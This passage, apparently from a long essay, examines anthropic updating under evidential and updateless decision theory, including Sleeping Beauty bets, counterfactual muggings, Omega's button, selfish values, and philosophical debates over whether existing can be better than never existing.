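Updating on one's existence causes a separate problem when an agent also ranks actions by what they would be evidence for, as evidential decision theory does. The usual illustration is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. When they wake her the second time, she doesn't remember the first.

In a game from Vincent Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails, and chooses Left or Right each time. Left pays 5 on heads, and Right pays 2 at each awakening on tails. Planning ahead, she prefers always choosing Left, which has an expected payoff of ½ · 5 = 2.5, to always choosing Right, which has ½ · 2 · 2 = 2. Suppose that when she wakes, she gives tails a probability of 2/3 because it involves twice as many awakenings, and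 she knows that she will choose the same way both times. She now values Left at (1/3) · 5 = 5/3 and Right at (2/3) · 2 · 2 = 8/3, so she chooses Right. She has counted the extra awakening twice, in the probability of tails and in the payoff.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example of this kind in which the number of people stays the same. A person thinks a mathematical statement is equally likely to be true or false. A calculator that is right 99% of the time outputs "true", and someone offers the person a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, this is obviously a bad bet.

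But suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of this person, each with a calculator and each offered the same bet if it shows "true". The person cares about the total winnings of all the copies. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true" and win $0.99N between them. If it is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", and they lose $10N between them. Weighting these totals by the updated probabilities gives 0.99 · 0.99N − 0.01 · 10N, or about $0.88N, so the person takes the bet. Weighting them by the prior probabilities gives ½ · 0.99N − ½ · 10N, a loss of about $4.5N.

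In the notation of naive updating, m is the share of copies that see "true". The total winnings already contain m as a factor, so if each betting copy wins or loses w, the score per copy is E[m² · w] / E[m]. Squaring m turns reasonable odds of 99 to 1 into 9,801 to 1.

One could remove either factor. Christiano kept the one in the payoff, because an agent that cares about all its copies, and whose choice matches theirs, has to add up their results. He dropped the updating because, in his view, the usual arguments for it are about how to bet. He therefore treats updating as a description of what happens inside a correct expected-utility calculation, not as a step to carry out beforehand.

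The double count depends on an agent caring about its copies. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) had already proposed making decisions in such cases without assigning anthropic probabilities, and found that selfish and altruistic agents should decide differently.

In the calculator case, the copies see the same displays whether or not they bet, so M is fixed and the value of k is irrelevant. Christiano's diagnosis still helps with Fallenstein's problem. In discussion, he suggested that excluding worlds where "you don't exist" should probably amount to excluding worlds where your decision has no effect. Such worlds add the same amount to the score of every option, so they don't need a value. This preserves most of the appeal of letting excluded worlds drop out. However, the empty world in the button problem still needs a value, because Omega leaves the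 world empty in response to what it predicts the agent will do.

### Updating as a norm for belief

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, rejects the assumption behind such criticisms, which is that a way of forming beliefs is only as good as the decisions it leads to. He discusses a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. With convenient numbers, they are:

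| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday, before the experiment | +17 | −14 |
| Bet at each awakening | −19 | +6 |
| Total if Beauty always accepts | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average. When Beauty wakes and gives tails a probability of 2/3, she calculates evidentially that the other bet is worth (1/3) · (−19) + (2/3) · 2 · 6, or about $1.67. She accepts both and loses $2 however the coin lands.

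DiGiovanni says that Beauty makes no mistake. If she can bind herself on Sunday, she will choose to take only the first bet, as her decision theory recommends. If she can't, then by the time she wakes she has reason to think tails more likely, and she no longer holds her Sunday viewpoint. Likewise, in the counterfactual mugging, he thinks an agent that can commit in advance should pay, but one that is "born into" the problem need not. Omega's created agent is an extreme example of the second kind, since it never had an earlier viewpoint. On this reasoning, it should update and not press the button.

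DiGiovanni also argues that beliefs have their own standards, such as spreading confidence equally over possibilities that one can't tell apart. If people had to stop updating because updating leads to bad results under evidential decision theory, their beliefs about the world would depend on their decision theory, and even on how altruistic they were. Somebody unsure which decision theory is right would have to adjust their beliefs about a coin toss to match. This is a strong argument about belief, but a person could accept all of it and still choose policies by their prior probabilities. To argue that people should act on their updated beliefs, DiGiovanni relies on the appeal of doing so, and on the thought that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

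One reader compared DiGiovanni's position to following two recipes for purple paint, one that adds the red before the blue and one that adds it after. Either recipe works, but following both doubles the red. DiGiovanni answered that the rule for updating concerns what to believe and evidential decision theory concerns what to do, so they aren't rival recipes. Another reader thought it odd that, if updating is correct, nearly every agent able to modify itself would choose to stop updating. DiGiovanni disagreed, because such agents stop when an earlier self expected to benefit, and someone whom no earlier self has bound is in a different position.

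Giving up updating may also fail to prevent sure losses. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a set of bets on which evidential agents are certain to lose money, whichever of the two standard probabilities they assign when they wake. DiGiovanni concludes that sure losses can't be a reason to prefer the more cautious kind of updating, which excludes only worlds where nobody has one's evidence. One could equally conclude that an evidential agent shouldn't even update that much.

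None of this explains where k comes from, but DiGiovanni doesn't need an explanation, since he defends updating itself and not the indifference rule as a substitute for it. But he does have to accept results like those of naive updating. He accepts them in the case of the message about a scandal because a perfect predictor sent the message, so it is logically impossible to refuse and find that there was no scandal.

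In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that a strong feeling about what to do in a thought experiment is not itself a reason to do it. At best, the feeling helps one find a reason, which must then be convincing on its own. This raises some doubt about Fallenstein's case against naive updating, which begins with the conviction that pressing the red button is crazy. But there is a reason behind the conviction, which is that pressing makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The complaint about k doesn't depend on a feeling about any case. The complaint is that a theory contains a number without explaining where it comes from.

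### Buying a ticket and copying the winner

This problem can arise without predictors. In an example by Lukas Finnveden, a researcher sympathetic to evidential decision theory, an agent cares only about how much money a charity receives. It has $10, which it can donate or spend on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. The agent can also cheaply create 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it likes. It considers buying the ticket and, if it wins, making 1,000 copies that have all its memories but don't know the result.

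Judged in advance, this plan gives the charity $1 on average instead of $10. But an agent that follows it and updates by the self-indication assumption will assign a 91% probability to having won, because the expected number of observers in its position is 0.01 · 1,001 = 10.01 in the winning case and 0.99 in the losing case. It therefore values the plan at $91 and buys the ticket. Copying yourself can't improve your luck, so the agent is clearly choosing what its evidence will show.

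Here M is the expected number of observers, which is 11 for the plan and 1 for donating the $10. Because M differs between the two options, the additive constant can change which one the indifference rule favors. On the original scale, the plan scores 0.01 · 1,001 · 100 = 1,001 and donating scores 10, so the agent buys the ticket. If the agent subtracts 100 from every utility, so that a $100 donation counts as zero, the plan scores −99 and donating scores −90, so the agent donates the $10. Naive updating recommends the ticket on both scales.

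*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform* (April 2026) concluded that an evidential agent should never update its prior. New information should change only whom the agent regards itself as deciding for. For example, a person who sees a blue sky would use the original prior to choose what is best for everyone like them who sees a blue sky.

He thinks the same goes for proofs. Suppose two statements each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and X says that both are. One agent proves the first statement, and a counterpart elsewhere tries to prove the second. If X is true, both succeed and both bet on X. If X is false, only the agent succeeds and bets. The agent's proof raises its probability for X from 25% to 50%. It also counts two winning bets if X is true and one losing bet if X is false, so it accepts odds of up to 2 to 1. The fair odds according to the prior are 1 to 1.

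One participant defended updating, agreeing that copying the winner is absurd but blaming evidential decision theory, which always recommends the action that would be the best news. An agent that instead chose actions by what they would change could update and still refuse the ticket. Another participant asked for a case where evidential decision theory manages the news *without* updating on one's own existence, and the defender offered the blackmail message. That example is not fully independent of such updating, because the agent's policy also affects whether the message arrives, and so whether there is an observer who has read it.

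Finnveden was not satisfied with his own conclusion either. A real person doesn't have a complete set of prior probabilities and can work one out only by thinking, which involves learning from arguments and proofs. He didn't know how to do that without the kind of updating he wanted to avoid. One suggestion was that indispensable beliefs can't cause the problem, because any agents similar enough to decide the same way would have to share them. Finnveden doubted this, since two agents might start from somewhat different assumptions and still reason the same way.

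## Not caring about worlds without oneself

Fallenstein's other justification for the indifference rule was that it might simply describe what an agent wants. Such an agent can follow the updateless rule with a selfish utility function.

The LessWrong commenter drnickbone raised this idea as an objection to the updateless treatment of the counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein had been using a version with much higher stakes, in which Omega tosses a coin with a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. It lands heads, and Omega asks the agent to choose H or T. If the agent chooses H, Omega creates a friendly artificial intelligence and humanity flourishes. If it chooses T, Omega destroys the world. On tails, Omega would have asked nothing, and humanity would have flourished only if Omega predicted that the agent would choose T on heads.

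If a flourishing world is worth 1 and a destroyed one 0, an updateless agent scores H at 0.001 and T at 0.999. So it chooses T, even though it knows the coin landed heads and its own world will end.

drnickbone objected that these utilities record only whether the future is good or bad, and not whether the agent is there to see it. That makes four outcomes: a good or a bad future with "me" in it, and a good or a bad future without "me". drnickbone's agent likes a good future of its own best and a bad one least. It places both of the other futures in between and rates them equally, because it doesn't care about worlds it doesn't belong to. With 1 and −1 for its own futures and k for the rest, the problem looks like this:

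| World | Prior probability | If the policy is H | If the policy is T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega asks | 0.001 | good future with me, 1 | bad future with me, −1 |
| Tails, Omega doesn't ask | 0.999 | bad future without me, k | good future without me, k |

H scores 0.001 + 0.999k and T scores −0.001 + 0.999k, so H is better by 0.002 whatever k is. The agent refuses the mugging even though it hasn't updated on anything. drnickbone concluded that the updateless rule doesn't solve the puzzle on its own, since the choice it recommends depends on the utility function. Perhaps it also needs a rule about which utility functions to allow, such as a veil of ignorance that hides from the agent who it is.

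### Values as part of the problem

Fallenstein replied that a decision theory shouldn't restrict what agents want. Under the updateless rule, someone who preferred extinction to survival should choose H, and so should someone who cares about a flourishing future only if they can take part in it.

Fallenstein later agreed that an agent should press the red button if it truly doesn't care about worlds where it isn't holding the button. Such an agent doesn't need a special indifference rule, because its utility function can assign k to those worlds directly, as long as the description of each outcome includes whether the observer exists.

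The puzzle remains for everyone else. A completely selfless person who updates on the coin and then does what seems best for the world also chooses H. Under the updateless rule, the same person would choose T, so the disagreement between updating and not updating doesn't depend on selfish preferences.

drnickbone's point has a stronger form, which Fallenstein acknowledged. The pull that people feel towards updating might be evidence about their utility function. Perhaps they really do give one value to all worlds without the deciding observer, and the selfless function they would write down is a mistake. The case for choosing T would then depend on an unstated instruction to use the function as written. Fallenstein had two reasons for using it. One was the trouble with k, which has no counterpart in updating.

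The other was a question about what an l-zombie, a possible mind that never runs, would value if it could influence the real world through Omega's prediction. Fallenstein imagined being in that position and definitely didn't stop caring altogether.

A real person is doing the imagining here, so the exercise can't reveal what it is like to be an l-zombie, but it doesn't have to. The utility function in question belongs to the real person and covers worlds without them. Plenty of people care about what happens after their death, and it would be a little odd if that concern vanished for worlds they had never been in. But this is one person's introspection, and drnickbone's agent could give the opposite answer without contradicting itself.

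### Who counts as oneself

Fallenstein also thought that hardly anybody has the preference that the indifference rule requires, because it is much narrower than selfishness. Someone with that preference would not care even about a person who was identical to them until five seconds ago, when Omega failed to hand that person a button.

In Nesov's original mugging, an ordinary egoist has a good reason to pay Omega the $100, because the person who collects the $10,000 on heads has the same body, past and bank account. The egoist should refuse in the green-sky version, where on heads the prize goes to humanity and nobody with the egoist's past exists.

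| Whose fortunes the updateless agent cares about | Nesov's mugging | The green-sky mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Only the observer who hears "tails" | refuses | refuses |
| The whole person, with one body and one past | pays | refuses |
| Everyone | pays | pays |

drnickbone had foreseen part of this complaint. By choosing H, the agent condemns many analogues of itself in other worlds, but it can answer that analogues of me still aren't me. That answer is easier to accept about somebody who grew up under a green sky than about oneself a few seconds ago.

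Armstrong found this gap in the meaning of "selfish" with his incubator puzzle. His example of ordinary selfishness is valuing only the happiness of future selves who form a single, slowly changing line through time. This doesn't specify how to value worlds in which the line splits or somebody else takes his place.

He suggests replacing theories of personal identity with statements about whom an agent values. On the psychological theory, people care about whoever inherits their memories and beliefs, and on the bodily theory they care about whoever has their body. This makes some old puzzles less troubling. In one, a student pays a fine for overdue library books, becomes a lawyer who remembers paying it, and in old age remembers her career but not the fine. If memory makes people identical, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, yet the old woman isn't the student. As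 a pattern of caring, this is untidy but not contradictory, since the student values all three and the old woman values only the lawyer and herself.

The most extreme case is an agent that regards itself as a new person at every moment and places no value on its selves at other moments. It would willingly jump off a cliff, because it thinks the person who hits the ground will be someone else. Armstrong calls this the most ridiculous selfish utility function, but adds that the agent itself wouldn't see a problem with it.

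The preference that Fallenstein dismissed resembles this one, but it neglects selves in other worlds rather than future selves. That difference may make it more common than Fallenstein supposed. According to Armstrong, people evolved to care about their own future because a person's choices affect their own later body more than anyone else's, so genes spread better in people who look after it. No such pressure favours caring about a self in a world that didn't happen. Many people who have just heard "tails" don't want to enrich the person they would have been on heads, and for some of them this may be a preference rather than a mistake about probability.

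A reader of Armstrong's argument doubted that the choice between versions of selfishness is arbitrary. People who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree about whether a penguin is one when they first see it, but there could still be a best answer. This is a fair objection to the claim that selfishness has no correct extension, but it doesn't help an agent that has to choose now. Until the agent settles who counts as itself, it can't tell which worlds should have the value k.

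### How k compares with a life

For an agent with this kind of preference, k is a legitimate number. The answer to Fallenstein's question about its origin is that k comes from a comparison with better and worse outcomes, as the traveller's utility for Bangkok does.

Someone who is indifferent among all the worlds without themselves gives those worlds the same utility, but this indifference doesn't determine how that utility compares with the utilities of worlds where they exist. drnickbone's ranking narrows this down only slightly, to somewhere between a good future and a terrible one.

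An agent's choice about the button that creates it can reveal k, the utility it assigns to non-existence. Suppose Omega never errs, and life after pressing is good (utility 1) with probability q and terrible (−1) otherwise. Pressing is then worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 and not pressing is worth k, so the agent presses if q is above (1 + k)/2. This threshold is 50% if k is 0, 90% if k is 0.8, and 10% if k is −0.8.

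All three agents choose H in the mugging, where their policy doesn't affect whether they exist. They disagree about whether to come into existence, and each may be right about its own preferences. A programmer who builds such an agent therefore has to ask what k should be, just as they have to ask how bad the terrible life is.

### Caring less

Wei Dai asked Fallenstein about agents that care less about worlds without themselves, but still care. His example was a mugging in which Omega asks for $100 on tails and pays only $101 on heads. A fully updateless agent pays, because it gains 50 cents on average. An agent that cares even slightly less about the other world refuses.

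We can express this with a weight w, where 1 means caring fully about the world without the observer and 0 means complete indifference. Paying is then worth ½ · w · 101 − ½ · 100, which is positive only if w is above 100/101, or about 0.99. In Nesov's version, with a prize of $10,000, w only has to be above 0.01. An agent with w = ½ accepts Nesov's mugging and refuses Wei Dai's. Many people's feelings are probably closer to this than to either extreme.

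drnickbone arrived at a similar position in a later comment. Most people would prefer a good future to a bad one even in worlds without them, but by much less than in their own. In the high-stakes mugging, such a person should choose H only if the difference matters more than 999 times as much in their own world, since the coin favoured tails by 999 to 1. drnickbone still leaned towards H, with some hesitation. Heads was so unlikely that the person might start to suspect they were in a simulation run by Omega, and choose T for the sake of the world outside.

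Partial caring doesn't make k go away. To shrink the differences between worlds, one has to choose a point to shrink them towards. If u is the impartial value of a world without the observer, the agent values that world at

k + w · (u − k).

In the mugging, k cancels, as before. Now suppose that Omega never errs and that the agent exists only if it would press a button. The world with the agent is worth 5, and the world without it is worth 8 from an impartial point of view. If w is ½ and k is 0, the agent values the second world at 4, so it presses. If k is 4, it values that world at 6 and does not press. A partial shift by c changes the gap between two policies by (1 − w) · c · (M(π₁) − M(π₂)), so the constant's effect shrinks to zero as w approaches 1, where the agent cares fully about worlds without itself.

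### Selfishness that depends on who is asking

Wei Dai took the middle position seriously because he thought that full updatelessness conflicts with human selfishness. Two copies of an updateless agent would both keep the original utility function and so agree on how much each of them matters, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself than about the other.

An updateless agent can value its copies unequally. For example, it could favour the copy in Room 1, in which case the copy in Room 2 would also favour the copy in Room 1. But the agent can't have *indexical* values, which use terms like "me" or "here" and so refer to different people or places depending on who holds them.

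In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- **Utility from perceptions:** the agent values only what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learner, works like this.
- **A fixed description:** the agent's utility function contains a detailed description of the agent from the start and never changes.
- **Shrinking concern:** the agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

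The agent with shrinking concern ends up with drnickbone's preferences. When it hears "tails", it stops caring about the person in the heads world and keeps the $100. Before the toss it would have wanted to pay, so it has a reason to rewrite itself in advance. Wei Dai says the same of the agent that values its perceptions. The agent with a fixed description has no such conflict, but Wei Dai doubts that humans work this way, because a newborn's brain contains no detailed description of its owner.

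One reader thought that a brain could use a pointer instead. A number that marks a position in a file refers to whatever data is stored there on the computer that holds the number, without describing it. Similarly, a brain could contain an instruction to look after whoever has that brain. This seems plausible as an account of human selfishness. But copying the brain also copies the pointer, and the two pointers then refer to different people, which is the conflict that worried Wei Dai.

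He gives a simple example of the drawback. Someone is about to copy an egoist, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist doesn't know which copy it will be, so it prefers the second option, which gives it 1 unit on average instead of half a unit. But after the copying, the copy that chooses takes the 1 unit for itself.

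In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that cares about both of its possible selves pays and always ends up $9,900 richer. If each possible self cares only about its own world and treats the other's choice as fixed, both refuse, and the agent gets nothing on either result. The commenter who proposed this version took it as evidence that the agent that cares about both selves is more rational.

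Others replied that selfish agents could pay too. The two selves reason so similarly that each can expect the other to make the same choice, which means paying benefits the one who pays. One could weaken that link by having Omega ask for $200 on tails, so that the two face different decisions. Even if the selfish selves do lose, they are like two prisoners who inform on each other and both get longer sentences. Their loss shows that their preferences leave them worse off and that they would gain from a binding agreement, but not that either ought to care about the other.

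In 2023 Wei Dai still listed indexical values among the unsolved problems of updateless decision theory. A researcher responded that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so failing to do so is a failure of rationality. The researcher compared this to people who plan to save money next year but spend it when the time comes. Their earlier and later selves want different things, and a rational agent should be able to negotiate a settlement between them. This argument works well for an egoist who expects to be copied, but less well for an agent that Omega creates in front of a button, because that agent has no earlier self to make the commitment.

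### Which values last

An agent whose utility function never changes has no reason of this kind to rewrite itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves a version of this for updateless agents that choose a whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For any policy in which the agent modifies itself, another policy leads to the same behaviour without the modification, so the two are equally good and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find the result very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation has no separate later self to trust or distrust.

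The proof works for any fixed utility function, so we can't use it to decide whether to care about worlds without ourselves. An agent that assigns utility k to all such worlds, and always has, is as stable as a perfect altruist. The proof doesn't cover an agent whose concern shrinks as it learns, because its later self maximises a different utility function.

Wei Dai thinks that an artificial agent of that kind would freeze its current values and become an agent with a fixed description of itself. A human might decide instead that the shrinking was a mistake, and try to restore the values they had before it. But someone who goes back to before their very first observation is no longer selfish at all. A third possibility is to keep one's selfishness and put up with the inconsistency. Wei Dai reached no conclusion about which is right. (A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*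 suggested that updating may be correct for the few who still have indexical values.)

He suggested reasons why an agent might stay selfish even if it could change. It might value being selfish for its own sake. It might also worry that an agent willing to prevent its selfish successors from existing would be less likely to exist itself, if its own existence depended on a similar decision. That worry has the same structure as Omega's button, and its strength depends on k.

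The economist Robin Hanson gives a condition under which a person, and not just a momentary observer, can have such a number. *It Is Good To Exist* treats each of us as many selves spread across times, possible worlds and perhaps copies. Each self has its own probabilities and utilities for whole worlds, which we could infer from its choices in real and imagined cases. If the selves agree closely enough on the value of worlds where some of them don't exist, "how much you want those selves to exist" has a clear meaning.

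drnickbone's agent fails this condition in the mugging. The self that hears "heads" doesn't care whether humanity survives on tails, while a self that lives in the tails world cares a great deal. Each can have its own k, but there is no single answer to how much the person wants either of them to exist. A person whose selves mostly agree can give one, as Hanson does. He would rather live on than die tomorrow, and he ranks a world in which none of his selves ever existed below both, so his k is lower than the value he places on a world where his life ends tomorrow.

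## Whether existing can be better for someone than never existing

Hanson can prefer to have existed without supposing that he would be badly off in a world without him. A utility function requires only the preference, which k represents. Whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing is a separate question, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call the existential question in *The Value of Existence*.

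Whether a person prefers to have existed can also depend on more than their wellbeing. *On the social and personal value of existence* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2015) describes a man whose life is mostly struggle and suffering. If a neighbour tells him that such a life isn't worth living, he can reasonably feel insulted. He has treated people well and pursued noble aims, and he values having existed despite his very low wellbeing. A villain who repents at the end of a comfortable life may instead regret having existed. So k need not equal the level of wellbeing at which a life stops being good for the person living it.

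### Nobody for it to be worse for

Derek Parfit in 1984 and John Broome in 1999 argued that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. Suppose existing is better for Nora than never existing. Then never existing would have been worse for her. But there would have been no Nora for it to be worse for, so the supposition must be false. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that, by the same reasoning, existing can't be worse for her either, however terrible her life.

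Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve break the argument into premises. Let A be a world where Nora has a good life and B a world where she never exists.

- **Converse:** if A is better for Nora than B, then B is worse for her than A.
- **Carry-over:** if B is worse for Nora than A, it would still be worse for her if B were the actual world.
- **No wellbeing:** someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing.
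- **No comparisons:** nothing is better or worse than anything else for someone who never exists.

The conclusion follows from the converse, carry-over and no-comparisons premises alone. The premise about wellbeing supports the no-comparisons premise, at least for anyone who thinks that "better for Nora" simply means "gives Nora more wellbeing".

Parfit thought that causing someone to exist could be good for them, but not better for them than never existing. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, he considers whether it would be in itself better if more people existed with lives worth living. On what he calls the Narrow Telic Principle, it could not be better, because never existing would not have been worse for those people.

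The difficulty arises when we compare a future in which everybody has an excellent life with one in which the same number of *different* people have hellish lives. If an outcome can be better only by being better for someone, and existence can't be better or worse for anyone than non-existence, then the excellent future isn't better than the hellish one. According to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, most philosophers have responded by giving up the first assumption. Others have tried to keep it by finding a fault in the argument about Nora.

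### Zero wellbeing or none

Melinda Roberts rejects both premises about people who never exist. In her example, Nora's life is unavoidably bad. Roberts says that Nora has no properties in a world where she doesn't exist, so her wellbeing there adds up to zero. Since her wellbeing is negative in the world where she exists, it would have been better for her never to have existed. Matthew Adler tentatively takes a similar position, and assigns potential people a utility of zero in outcomes where they don't exist.

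If this is right, then for an agent that cares only about its own wellbeing, k is the value of a life with zero wellbeing. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that Roberts contradicts herself, because having zero wellbeing is a property, and she says that the missing Nora has no properties.

Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, compare wellbeing with temperature. Zero degrees is a temperature, so something at zero degrees is colder than something at 20 degrees, but something with no temperature is neither colder nor warmer than anything. In the same way, a life in which good and bad balance out has neutral value for the person living it, while non-existence has no value for them, not even neutral value. The philosopher Ori Herstein likewise holds that people who don't exist have no wellbeing, rather than zero wellbeing.

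Ingmar Persson thinks that non-existence is neutral for a merely possible being. He compares such a being to an infant born without the capacity for consciousness. Nothing is good or bad for the infant, he says, yet its condition is worse for it than a good conscious life would be. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the infant is at least a living animal, so its condition could be neutral for it. They also doubt that the infant would benefit from acquiring a working brain. If people are essentially beings with a capacity for consciousness, the brain would bring somebody new into existence.

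Bykvist accepts all four premises. This doesn't commit him to indifference about creating people, because he and Campbell think that if an action would lead to someone having a good life, that is itself a reason to do it. Persson had objected that there would be no such reason if one didn't act on it, since nobody would then exist to benefit. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the reason depends on what *would* happen if one acted, which is the same whether or not one does.

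The distinction between zero and nothing matters for wellbeing, but it doesn't prevent an agent from having a k. Comparing Nora's wellbeing in two worlds requires her to have a level of wellbeing in both. But she can still compare the worlds themselves, because a world without her is still a world. Assigning it a utility of zero doesn't imply that she would have zero wellbeing in it.

### Comparing without a level

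Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that existing can be better for a person than never existing, but they reject the inference that never existing would have been worse for her if she had never existed. In their view, "better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs. The states of affairs are abstract, so they exist even if they never come about, but a person exists only by being alive. Since Nora is alive, her existing can be better for her than her never existing. If she had never lived, the relation would not have held, because there would have been no Nora for either state to be better or worse for.

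Preferences work the same way. Hanson prefers a world that contains him, but if he had never existed he would have had no preferences.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a guardian angel who cares only about Nora, which lets them compare worlds without giving her a level of wellbeing in the one where she never exists. One world is better for Nora than another if her angel would prefer it for her sake. The angel would prefer a good life to no life and no life to a bad one. They admit that "for her sake" may have to be explained using "better for her", which would make the definition circular, but they think a circular definition can still be informative.

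Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept carry-over as well, so they must say that never existing would have been worse for Nora even if she had never existed. They weaken the last premise to the claim that nothing is better or worse for a person who exists in none of the worlds being compared. Their example is a son that Nelson might have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. If the son would have had a great life, they say, it is worse for him that he never existed. They find this no more mysterious than the claim that it is worse for the Pope not to have married.

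They need only a level of wellbeing at which an actual life would be exactly as good for the son as never existing, so they don't assign a level to his never existing either. Omega's button could reveal an agent's k in the same way, without measuring anything in the empty world.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve disagree with Arrhenius and Rabinowicz about what happens once a decision is final. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be awful. The child's guardian angel would prefer that they didn't, so it seems better for the child not to exist. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz must withdraw this judgment once the couple irrevocably decide against having the child, because there will never be anyone for it to be true of. It is odd to have to withdraw it, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve have to treat a person as something like a set of descriptions that covers many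 possible worlds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that abstract things don't have bodies and can't be happy or sad.

| | Converse | Carry-over | No wellbeing | No comparisons | Can existing be better for Nora? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit, Broome, Bykvist | accept | accept | accept | accept | no |
| Roberts | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | yes |
| Arrhenius and Rabinowicz | accept | reject | accept | accept | yes |
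| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | accept | accept | accept | reject | yes |

An agent deciding whether to press Omega's button doesn't need to settle whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Even Broome grants that a person can prefer one history to another without existing in both.

### One second of life

In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer gives a different argument that never existing can be worse for someone. Suppose that something is a person if and only if it has enough of some property that comes in degrees, such as a mental capacity. In one case, a thing has just enough of the property for one second and then perishes. It was a person, Lucy, who would otherwise have had 80 good years, so her death is a great loss to her. In the other case, the thing perishes without ever having quite enough of the property to be a person. With slightly more, it would have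 been Lucy and had the same 80 years.

According to Broome, no one loses anything in the second case. Pummer finds it implausible that such a slight difference in the facts could make such a large difference in value, especially since the 80 years could be 1,080. He concludes that never existing can be worse for Lucy.

Pummer acknowledges that not everyone shares this intuition. Someone who thinks there can be no loss without a person to suffer it will expect a sharp change at the point where a person first exists. But if the argument works, it also suggests roughly where k is. A life of one second is worth almost nothing to the person who lives it, and if small differences in the facts can't make large differences in value, never existing should be worth almost nothing too.

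### Not knowing who one is, or whether one is anyone

The additive constant also affects comparisons between populations. A traditional way to compare populations impartially is to choose between them from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which person one will be. William Vickrey and John Harsanyi developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s, before John Rawls named it.

In Thomas's version (*Topics in Population Ethics*, 2016), one population is better than another exactly when an equal chance of each life in the first would be better for an individual than an equal chance of each life in the second. Thomas derives this from three principles.

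1. It doesn't matter which of them has which life, so tossing a coin to decide would be just as good.
2. Only each person's own chances matter. With the coin toss, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of x and y, so it would be just as good if both got x on heads and both got y on tails.
3. Ann and Bob are now in the same position whatever happens, so the arrangement is as good as an even chance of x and y is for one individual.

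Someone who values equality may reject the second step, because the new arrangement guarantees that Ann and Bob are equally well off. Thomas replies that this person would then have to accept the new arrangement even if it slightly worsened both Ann's and Bob's prospects.

If one of the two "lives" is non-existence, the last step requires a value for a *chance* of not existing. Let there be N possible people, of whom n exist, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. Somebody who has an equal chance of being each possible person, and who values non-existence at k, has an expected utility of

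(1/N) · (u₁ + … + uₙ + (N − n) · k) = k + (1/N) · the sum of (uᵢ − k).

This has the same form as the indifference rule's score when non-existence is worth k, with n/N as the existence probability. Since N and the k at the front are the same for every population, only the sum of (uᵢ − k) affects the ranking. Three well-known theories of population ethics correspond to different treatments of non-existence:

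- **Total utilitarianism** ranks populations by the sum of their members' utilities. This is the formula with k at zero.
- **Critical-level utilitarianism** subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's utility before adding up. The critical level is k.
- **Average utilitarianism** divides the sum by the number of people who exist. This is the expected utility of someone who is certain to exist but doesn't know as whom.

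Suppose the choice is between 10 people at a utility of 5 and 20 people at 3.

| | 10 people at 5 | 20 people at 3 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 60 | 20 people |
| Total, after subtracting 2 from everyone | 30 | 20 | 10 people |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 10 people |
| Average, after subtracting 2 from everyone | 3 | 1 | 10 people |

Subtracting 2 from everyone reverses the total ranking because it takes 40 points from the larger population and 20 from the smaller one. It lowers both averages by 2, so their order stays the same. The shift is partial because non-existence stays at zero, and it has the same effect as raising the critical level from 0 to 2. If non-existence also went down by 2, the larger population would still be better. The two populations are equally good when k is 1.

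Which formula applies depends on what the person behind the veil knows. In Rawls's version, they know that they exist, so one person with a utility of 100 is better than a hundred people with a utility of 99 each. Gregory Kavka objected in 1975 that this neglects the interests of people who might or might not exist. He proposed giving the person an equal chance of being anyone who exists in either population and assigning zero utility to not existing, which led him to total utilitarianism. One of his answers to the worry that nobody can doubt their own existence was that a guardian could choose on behalf of a client who might never exist.

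### The zero in disguise

Thomas considers a rule that might seem to keep the total ranking without giving non-existence a value. It takes the average value of a prospect for a person, given that they exist, and multiplies it by their chance of existing. This is the same calculation as in the indifference rule, except when existence is impossible.

Suppose someone has a frozen embryo that would become Jill. They can toss a coin and incubate the embryo only if it lands heads, in which case her life will be worth 10. Or they can incubate the embryo for certain, in a way that makes her life worth 6. Under the rule, the coin toss is worth ½ · 10 = 5 and the certain life is worth 6, so the certain life is the better option.

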